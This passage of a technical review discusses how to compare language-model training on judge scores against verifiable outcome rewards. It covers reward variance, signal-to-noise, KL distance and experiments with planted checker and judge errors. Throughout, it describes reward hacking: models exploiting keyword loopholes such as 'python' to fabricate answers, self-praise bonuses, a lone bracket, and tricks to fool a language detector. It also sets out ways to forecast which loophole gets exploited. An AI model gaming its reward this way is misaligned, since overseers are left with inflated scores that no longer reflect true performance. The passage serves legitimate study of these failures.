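HERO's separate ranges gave higher accuracy than a weighted average of the two rewards. On the easily checked tests, Tao and colleagues got 62.0% with HERO and between 55.9% and 58.7% with the average, depending on the weight. Most of HERO's benefit came from grading the failures. On one of the test sets with hard-to-check answers, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 68.4% when the reward model graded only failing responses, and to 65.2% when it graded only passing ones.

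HERO makes the outcome reward about as dense as the judge's score, but the added grades come from a judge, in this case a reward model, and carry its biases along with its useful information. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the narrow range of these grades doesn't limit the judge's influence in a group where every response fails. At a success rate of 5%, the reward model alone would determine the update in about 66% of groups. An outcome arm with this reward would be a judge arm most of the time, so it can't show what happens without a judge.

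HERO can still help show how much a check on results reduces gaming of a judge. One arm would train on the judge alone and the other on HERO with the same judge. Their rewards have similar density, but only HERO includes the check, so the comparison would be the difference in gaming between the two arms. Tao and colleagues report accuracy for both kinds of training but don't compare how far each reward rose above true performance.

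### Thinning the judge's signal

The experimenter could make the judge's signal rarer instead of making the outcome reward's signal more frequent. If 34% of the outcome arm's groups are informative, the judge arm would use the judge's scores in a random 34% of its groups and set every advantage to zero in the rest. This is a proposal, not a published method. It needs no new reward, and it saves money because the judge doesn't have to score the ignored groups.

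The ignored groups should stay in the batch, because unanimous groups stay in the outcome arm's batch under ordinary GRPO. The share of informative groups also has to change during training. If the success rate rises from 5% to 20%, the outcome arm's informative share rises from 34% to 83%, and a judge arm fixed at 34% would have too few informative groups to match it. The experimenter can run the outcome arm first, record its share at each step and apply the same shares to the judge arm.

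If thinning removes most of the gaming gap, the judge arm's more frequent signal probably caused much of it. If the gap remains, the cause may still be the content of the groups rather than grounding. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of the judge arm's remaining groups contain no correct response, while every informative group in the outcome arm contains at least one. The experimenter could remove this difference by using the judge's scores only in groups where the checker finds both correct and wrong responses. But the checker's results would then determine which judge scores are used, so the judge arm would no longer be free of grounding.

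## Matching variance, signal-to-noise ratio or the amount of optimization

Two rewards can give a signal in the same groups but differ in how far apart they score the responses. One judge may score eight responses between 0.1 and 0.9, while another ranks them in the same order but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51. An experimenter can either try to match the strength of the signal or leave both rewards unchanged and compare the arms after the same amount of optimization.

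### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the spread of the scores limits how fast a model can learn. They measure it for each prompt by the reward variance:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two responses sampled independently from the model, and r is the reward. Responses the model rarely generates hardly affect the average, so the same reward can have a high variance for one model and a low variance for another. Reward models are usually evaluated by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so it can be perfect even when the variance is close to zero.

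Their main theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the model. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the training reward, because a model that receives nearly equal scores for all its likely responses hardly changes. For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0475 at 5%. If C stays the same, the minimum time is about 1.7 times as long at 5%, and the actual time could be longer.

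A second theorem concerns a simplified model with a separate parameter for each possible response. This model can take arbitrarily long to learn from a perfectly accurate reward, yet learn quickly from one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. Learning is fast in the second case because the inaccurate reward gives one good response a far higher score than any other. The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so Razin and colleagues also tested it in ordinary training.

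They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model three times with each reward, for six epochs (passes through the prompts) each time. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the model's own responses. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward, which kept its rankings but moved the scores closer together. The table gives each reward's properties before training, with all the rewards on a common scale.

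| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

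The flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the reward models, and sometimes fell as the trained model gamed them. An experimenter comparing a judge arm with an outcome arm could therefore find the judge arm ahead on true performance early in training and behind later.

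The next table shows how closely each property tracked the gains after one epoch, as Pearson correlations.

| Property | Gain in training reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the model's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm. Each was calculated from only a handful of rewards, including the flattened reward, which had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Variance alone was not enough either. When Razin and colleagues trained several models of up to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of up to 8 billion, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in training reward but, because it was inaccurate, not in true reward.

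### Why equal variance is not an equal signal

An experimenter could match the variance by multiplying the outcome reward by a constant. If the judge's scores have a variance of 0.19 on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 gives the outcome reward the same variance. But the model still learns nothing from the 66% of groups that contain only failures, and GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In preliminary experiments, they found that rescaling didn't alter their results. They warn that rescaling also increases the noise in the estimated gradient.

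Random errors can raise the variance without adding information. In the earlier recipe for matching error rates, the flips raise the outcome reward's variance on such a prompt from 0.043 to 0.178, and only about 11% of the new variance comes from whether the response is correct. Two arms could have the same reward variance even if it is mostly signal in one and mostly noise in the other, so the experimenter needs to know how much of the variance is signal.

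### Estimating the noise by scoring again

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, estimate this by scoring each response several times. Their report describes language models that Thomson Reuters adapted for legal, tax and news work, where judges supply many of the rewards. They use the estimate to reject poor judge prompts and settings before training. It takes three steps:

1. Score every response several times with the same judge and settings, and calculate the variance of each response's scores. The average of these variances is the re-scoring noise.
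2. Take one score for each response, as training would, and calculate the variance within each group. The average over groups and over possible choices of score is the total spread.
3. Subtract the re-scoring noise from the total spread. The remainder is the variance between responses, which the method treats as signal.

Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the square root of signal variance over noise variance, so

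SNR² = total spread / re-scoring noise − 1

Suppose a judge's scores have a total variance of 0.05 within groups, of which 0.04 is re-scoring noise. The signal variance is then 0.01, so SNR² is 0.25 and SNR is 0.5. Every group of eight may look informative, but four-fifths of the variance within groups comes from noise that would change if the judge scored the same responses again.

Chen and colleagues found that SNR helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, though they call it an imperfect diagnostic and don't try to maximize it. They say it can't show whether a judge agrees with experts, which they check separately. They also state that SNR is zero on average for a judge whose scores don't depend on quality, but that holds only if the scores don't depend on anything else in the response either. A judge that scored purely by length would give a response the same score each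 time, so its re-scoring noise would be zero and its SNR infinite.

A cache of past scores can similarly distort the noise estimate. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, stores judge scores so that identical content always gets the same score. If the experimenter left such a cache on while rescoring, the noise would appear to be zero. The stored score would still contain random error, and the model would receive the same error every time it produced that content.

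Other papers use the same term for the gradient. *SPEED-RL* (2025) divides the squared size of the estimated gradient by its variance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) connects the gradient to the reward by proving that

gradient SNR ≤ √G × √(reward variance) / reward noise

where G is the number of responses per prompt and reward noise is a standard deviation. Going from 8 responses to 32 doubles this upper limit, so it can make up for twice as much noise. However, a high limit doesn't guarantee a good gradient, and the formula doesn't check whether the reward measures the right thing.

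### When bias counts as signal

Wang and colleagues' equation splits a score into true quality, bias and noise, and an invented example shows how far re-scoring can mislead. Suppose these terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.21, 0.09 and 0.01 within a group. The 0.21 is the variance of a correct-or-incorrect measure of quality when the model succeeds 30% of the time. The ratios below are of variances, without the square root that Chen and colleagues take.

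| What counts as signal | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that stays the same on re-scoring | 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
| True quality only | 0.21 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 2.1 |

The judge's bias stays the same when it scores a response again, so the re-scoring ratio includes that bias in the signal. Averaging four scores for each response would cut the noise to 0.0025. This would raise the re-scoring ratio from 30 to 120, but the ratio for true quality only from 2.1 to about 2.3. An experimenter who chose judges by re-scoring could spend four times as much on scoring for almost no improvement.

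To match the judge's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 2.1, the experimenter can add random noise with a variance of 0.10 to an error-free outcome reward, or flip about 7.7% of its verdicts. Both arms would then have the same SNR for true quality, but 90% of the judge's unwanted variance would be bias, which a model can learn to exploit, while all of the outcome arm's would be random noise. In a small step toward higher-scoring responses, the average of each component of the reward grows in proportion to its variance. The judge arm would therefore gain about 0.43 points of bias for each point of true quality (0.09 divided by 0.21). The outcome arm would gain no bias, because the next set of responses gets new noise.

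Measuring the ratio for true quality requires the oracle reward. If the three terms are uncorrelated, the experimenter can calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the oracle reward within each prompt, square it, and divide the square by one minus the square. In the example, the correlation is about 0.82, which gives a ratio of 2.1. Having the judge score the same responses again then shows how much of the remaining variance is noise and how much is bias. This procedure is a proposal based on the equation, not a published method. It fails if the oracle shares the judge's biases, because it then counts the shared bias as quality.

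### Comparing arms at equal KL distance

An experimenter can also keep both rewards as they are instead of matching their statistics, save the models at regular intervals during training, and compare versions that have changed equally from the starting model. The usual measure of change is KL distance. To estimate it, the experimenter samples responses from the trained model, divides each one's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. At a KL distance of 3, a typical response is about 20 times as probable as before.

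Two arms trained for the same number of steps can end up at very different KL distances from the initial policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If one arm moves three times as fast because more of its groups are informative, it would reach about nine times the KL distance in the same number of steps.

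Their paper is the main source for using KL distance in this way. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% for testing, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each of these. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the true reward followed

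R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both formulas, α sets how fast the true reward rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had the same α but a smaller β. The reinforcement-learning formula gives an infinite slope at a distance of zero, so Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold near zero.

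The table applies it to two invented judges, both with α = 1.

| KL distance | True reward, β = 0.4 | True reward, β = 0.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

At a distance of 4, the two judges seem almost equally good. By 100, the model trained on the weaker judge has lost more than half of its peak gain in true reward. The apparent effect can therefore be small or large depending on the distance chosen, so the experimenter needs to report the whole curve for each arm.

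### Cautions about KL distance

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling to reach the same true reward. Changes to a model that are unrelated to the reward can also add KL distance without increasing performance or gaming, while a well-targeted change that adds little KL distance can greatly alter the model's behavior.

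A two-arm experiment uses the same algorithm in both arms, so their warning doesn't rule out the comparison. But the reward, like the algorithm, can affect how much a model improves at a given KL distance. Razin and colleagues found that at the same true reward, models trained with more accurate rewards were usually closer to their starting point. Random noise can also move a model away from its starting point without teaching it anything, so an outcome arm with many flipped labels may have learned less than a judge arm at the same distance. An average over prompts also doesn't show which prompts the model changed on. The judge arm may have changed mostly on hard prompts, where the outcome arm got no signal.

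Gao and colleagues suggest the training reward as another measure of optimization, and by that measure reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike. This works when both methods optimize the same reward. When one arm trains on outcome rewards and the other on judge scores, a gain of 0.2 in the judge's score has no equivalent in the share of answers that pass a check.

Using a KL penalty to bring the arms to the same distance is also risky. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, but it widened the gap between the training reward and the true reward at a given KL distance. They note that this result may depend on the training settings. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training had made gaming about 10 percentage points less common than the base model's behavior would have implied. A stronger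 penalty removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. If one arm needs a stronger penalty than the other, the penalty itself could create a difference in gaming. Choosing checkpoints at the same distance avoids this problem.

### Later findings about KL distance

The curve has also fit data outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

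Individual points on a plot of reward against KL distance can be unreliable, though. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) made such plots for two algorithms by training models with different penalties. Reward didn't rise steadily with distance, which the paper attributes to substantial statistical noise in training. Comparing one run from each arm at the same distance could easily rank the arms in the wrong order.

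Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

gain in true reward ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

If a reward model is trained on M comparisons, the data can't support further gains once the experimenter allows a KL distance beyond roughly log M, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Doubling the data moves this point by only about 0.7. This rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tests used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses, but not reinforcement learning, which uses more KL distance.

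The rule suggests that in a two-arm experiment, a trained reward model has a limit that depends on its data. An answer checker doesn't learn from comparisons, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The gap between the arms at equal KL distance would then depend on whether the experimenter chose a distance below or above the reward model's limit.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed here, although it covers training robots rather than language models. A robot arm had to open the middle of several drawers. In one condition, the reward came from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. In the other, it came from the simulator's own measure of task completion. Both conditions used the same starting policy, algorithm and training budget. Luo and colleagues counted wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened another drawer and failed at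 its task. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on edited images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Wrong-object failures increased 9.2 points more (±3.8) with Robometer than with task completion. Policies trained with Robometer had moved about as far in KL distance as policies whose rewards didn't cause the problem, and the difference remained when Luo and colleagues compared policies at the same distance. More optimization therefore can't explain the difference.

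For the last row, Luo and colleagues edited the images to put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then had Robometer score them. The judge and its scale stayed the same, but opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress, and most of the increase in failures disappeared. This suggests that the increase came from a specific bias in the judge rather than from the density of its scores. It also shows that a judge can avoid this kind of gaming without access to the simulator's result, if the experimenter can find and remove the bias.

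### Comparing arms at equal true performance

Experimenters can also compare saved models with the same oracle reward, for example the first saved model in each arm that solves 60% of the test problems. They then measure gaming, such as the share of wrong responses that pass. This way, they don't have to account for how efficiently each reward uses KL distance.

An arm can reach the same performance at more than one point in training. In the invented example with β = 0.4, the true reward is 1.45 at a KL distance of 4 and again at about 57, after it has peaked and fallen. The model would be gaming its reward far more at the later point. Comparing the arms when each first reaches the chosen level avoids the ambiguity, but it excludes the period when gaming does the most damage. No comparison is possible if one arm collapses before reaching that level, as with the judge that Zhao and colleagues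 studied.

Matching on performance can also hide part of the effect. If gaming slows the judge arm's true progress, the experimenter has to train that arm longer to reach the same performance. The comparison then shows how much gaming accompanies a given level of skill, but it leaves out the extra training, which is a drawback of using the judge. Luo and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, because the policies trained on task completion succeeded slightly more often and had far fewer wrong-object failures than those trained with Robometer.

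### Whether noise changes only the speed

If noise only slowed learning, comparing the arms at equal performance would remove its effect, because the noisy arm would reach the same performance with more training. Rad and colleagues predict that, when J is above 0 and there is no KL penalty, random errors only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more computation makes up for noise.

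They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO, and flipped the checker's verdicts on single responses. They tried FPRs and FNRs from 0 to 0.5 in every combination, each with 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. That made 108 runs for each model, all scored afterwards with the exact checker. More responses improved accuracy at every noise level, but the gap between clean and noisy training persisted. For the larger model, they summarize final accuracy with this formula:

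accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565 FPR + 0.577 FNR − 0.936 FPR² − 1.052 FNR² − 1.978 FPR × FNR + 0.0344 log₂(responses per prompt)

Each doubling of the responses per prompt adds about 3.4 points of accuracy. With both error rates at 0.4, the formula gives an accuracy about 18 points below clean training. Closing this gap would take about 36 times as many responses per prompt, far beyond the tested range.

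The formula has no term that combines noise with the number of responses, so it gives the same gap at 8 responses as at 32 and can't show whether the gap shrinks as computation grows. It also fits poorly near zero noise, where it implies that either kind of error alone improves accuracy at first. With no false positives, an FNR of 0.27 adds about 8 points according to the formula, which contradicts the paper's statement that false negatives always hurt. Each configuration had only one run, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

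In an additional experiment with equal error rates, the trade-off looked less one-sided. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 64 responses per prompt and 30% of verdicts flipped than with 4 responses and no flips. For the smaller model, this was true even with 40% flipped. Sampling 16 times as many responses could therefore more than make up for heavy noise, but only compared with a clean run that had very few responses.

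Mitsuhashi and colleagues' results don't refute Rad and colleagues' prediction, for two reasons. First, the prediction concerns longer training, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of responses and stopped every run after one epoch. They report that the training reward had leveled off well before then, but also that noisy runs took many more steps to reach their final accuracy, and they didn't explore that trade-off. Second, they used a small KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise lowers final accuracy when there is a penalty.

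Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more damage than false positives, but their formula for the smaller of their two models, with 0.5 billion parameters, shows the opposite. At a rate of 0.3, that model loses about 6 points from false positives alone and about 2 from false negatives alone. It was also the less accurate model, which fits the earlier calculation that false positives do more harm while a model is usually wrong. This explanation is tentative because each configuration was run only once.

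Until longer experiments test this, an experimenter can't assume that a noisy arm will eventually reach the same accuracy as a clean one. Comparisons at equal performance have to stay within the range that both arms reach. With heavy noise, that range may cover only the early part of the clean arm's training, when models often haven't begun to game their reward. Equal gaming in that range would therefore not show that the arms stay equal later.

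## Whether equal error rates produce equal gaming

Matching the error rates of two rewards is a fair control only if those rates determine how much a model games its reward. Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They found that the same error rate can be nearly harmless or ruinous, depending on which responses the checker gets wrong.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

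The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new sums per step and four responses to each. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an error-free checker. They then planted four kinds of error, one at a time:

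- Random errors: the checker flips 20% or 50% of its verdicts on wrong answers, or on correct ones.
- Layout errors: the checker fails correct answers that contain a common formatting mark, or those that lack it.
- Tolerance errors: the checker passes wrong answers that are within 10% or 100% of the correct value.
- Keyword errors: the checker passes any response that contains "Certainly", or any that contains "python".

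The table gives accuracy on 500 other sums after training, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

| Errors in the training reward | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers with the mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
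| Passes answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Passes "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three patterns. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level of error-free training. In a plateau, it rises but stops well short of that level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. Random errors and layout errors mostly caused delays. Tolerance errors and "Certainly" caused plateaus, and "python" caused a collapse in both models. The patterns were much the same across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

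Random errors still lowered OLMo's performance, though. When half of its correct answers were randomly marked wrong, it finished 13.5 points below error-free training. It may have been catching up when training stopped, but after 500 steps a control arm with that much noise could look very different from a clean one.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker failed every correct answer written in English, so its FNR started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the task after a long delay. A model can't avoid the error if the checker fails every answer on some topic, so it can't learn that topic from the checker.

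The false positives did more harm, for two reasons. With tolerance errors, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a 1, so few groups were informative and learning stalled. With "python", the models learned a harmful habit from the reward. They wrote a short program, made up its output and gave that as the answer. For the sum above, for example, they gave −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

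A checker with a lower initial FPR can also lead to a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct value. If the answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10%, the original checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, and the one-sided checker accepts only 100 to 110. The one-sided checker has the lower initial FPR, but both models ended up less accurate when trained with it, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the models steadily toward overestimating or underestimating. An experimenter who compared these two checkers by their error rates before training would have ranked them in the wrong order.

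### Conditional advantage

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

A* is the advantage a response would get from an error-free checker. C(t) is positive if responses with the pattern tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

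Suppose two of eight responses are correct. With an error-free checker, each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. One phrase appears in both correct responses and in two wrong ones, so its conditional advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4, or about +0.58. A second phrase appears only in two wrong responses, so its conditional advantage is about −0.58.

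Suppose one checker wrongly passes responses containing the first phrase, and another wrongly passes those containing the second. In this group, both checkers give a 1 to the two correct responses and to two of the six wrong ones, so both have an FPR of 2/6 and an FNR of 0, and error counts can't distinguish them. But a model can adopt the first phrase and still solve the problem, whereas adopting the second means writing more responses that fail.

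Egashira and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they trained the model once with a checker that passed any response containing that phrase. The table shows four of these runs.

| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
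| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one was about twice as common at the start. The model dropped the rarer phrase while learning to solve the sums, but it adopted the more common one and ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare, because they appeared with correct answers, and they led to plateaus.

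The outcome depends on the model as well as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so for that model the faulty checker worked as well as a perfect one.

Gaming also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the keyword and learned almost as well as with an error-free checker. This is probably because a wrong response with the keyword then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than an ordinary response earns once the model solves more than half of the sums. A judge whose systematic errors are mixed with a lot of random noise may therefore be harder to game than a consistent judge with the same bias.

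### Biases planted in a judge

A similar pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge. A 27-billion-parameter model scored responses against a rubric, and a second check added 0.5 points if the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The bonus was the same size in all eight settings, yet the 4-billion-parameter policy began to exploit it at very different times.

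They explain the timing with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses, much like a positive conditional advantage.

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
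| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Blessings | Not reported | Not during the run |
| Medical | Format | Not reported | Not during the run |

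Wang and colleagues suspect that the last two features were too rare in their fields for the policy to find in time. The relationship is only suggestive, because it rests on six points, most with one run each, but it held when they changed the size of the bonus.

The self-praise bias took the longest to appear and lowered the benchmark score the most. After training on medical prompts with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. With the two biases that appeared before step 100, it scored 43.2 and 44.4. Stopping the experiment at step 400 would have revealed the gaming in those two cases but not in the self-praise case.

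### The initial share of accepted errors

In the arithmetic experiments, a harmful phrase took over only if it was common enough at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for this kind of growth. They assume a pass-or-fail verifier with no false negatives, and follow q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Under exact gradient training, q grows if and only if

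(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. It can also be negative, and then learning the task favors correct responses over accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute more to the update when they are more common. If the first term is −0.3 and the squared distance is 1, q shrinks when it starts below 0.3 and grows when it starts above 0.3.

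The same FPR can put a model on either side of such a threshold. With an FPR of 0.20, 17% of accepted responses are wrong if the model succeeds half the time, but 79% are wrong if it succeeds 5% of the time.

In a simple simulated choice task, Moya and colleagues started training with q at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The verifier's reward kept rising in all three cases. Correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

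They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier part wrong. The model had first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% were failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The reward came from a program that compared digits with the right answer, not from a judge, and the model still gamed it almost completely.

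The formula also shows why random flips behave differently. If a verifier passes wrong responses at random, the accepted errors are a random sample of all wrong responses, so s_H equals s_N. The left-hand side then becomes −(1 − q) ‖s_G − s_N‖², which is negative as long as the model can still learn to separate correct responses from wrong ones. The share of accepted errors therefore falls, whatever its initial value, which agrees with the prediction by Rad and colleagues for any J above 0. The derivation for random flips follows from the formula but is not a result in the paper.

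### Predicting which loophole a model will find

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* turns these two ingredients, how often a model produces an error and how often the judge accepts it, into a forecast made before training:

exposure = share of responses with the pattern × judge's FPR for the pattern

Suppose a model writes one empty claim of correctness in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while the model writes another in 1% of its responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the first claim is rewarded about 3.1 times per step and the second about 2.3 times, so the model will probably exploit the first.

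The paper tests the forecast on 14 known patterns, such as a lone bracket or a false claim of authority. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these too rarely for them to matter, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. In six further runs with only two patterns planted, the one with higher exposure again always came first.

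A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. The study included two judges that Huang and colleagues had compared, one fine-tuned from the other. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (97.9% on ordinary answers) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one. The starting policies were the same for both judges. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

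The choice of prompts affected gaming as much as the choice of judge. Exploitation occurred only on problems the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, not on those it had solved five to seven times. On the hard problems, an accepted trick was often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, so it received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. Two arms with equal error rates but different prompts could therefore show different amounts of gaming.

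The forecast covers only the first loophole. In some runs, a second pattern later took over, which had low exposure at the start but which the judge accepted more often. The evidence also comes from one small policy with planted patterns, so the method may do worse on patterns that a larger model develops by itself.

### The same number of flips in different places

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, hold the number of errors fixed more strictly than any of these studies. They compare two ways of turning a judge's rubric verdicts into a reward. The first is the share of criteria met. The second is an estimate of the response's overall quality, from a statistical model that accounts for how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones.

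They corrupted the verdicts in eight ways, all with the same expected number of flips, and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from the uncorrupted plain score. The table shows four of the eight. A positive difference means the statistical reward stayed closer to the clean signal, and the last two columns count comparisons in which one reward was clearly ahead.

| Where the flips fell | Average difference | Statistical reward ahead | Plain score ahead |
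|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, in both directions | −0.8 points | 0 | 17 |
| All criteria, toward passing | +0.7 points | 15 | 0 |
| Longer responses, toward passing | −1.2 points | 0 | 19 |
| 30% of the criteria, in both directions | +5.1 points | 19 | 0 |

The better reward depends on where the errors fall and in which direction they go. The plain score did better when verdicts were flipped in both directions across all criteria, but the statistical reward was clearly ahead when such flips fell on only 30% of the criteria. Yazdani and colleagues calculated these results from stored responses without training a model on the corrupted verdicts, so the results concern the direction of the first update and not gaming.

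They also found that when their judge evaluated the same response three times, a single verdict differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time on average. Random flips drawn separately for each response imitate this kind of unstable error. If a judge this consistent is wrong on 5% or 10% of criteria, most of its errors must be repeatable, and those are the errors a model can learn.

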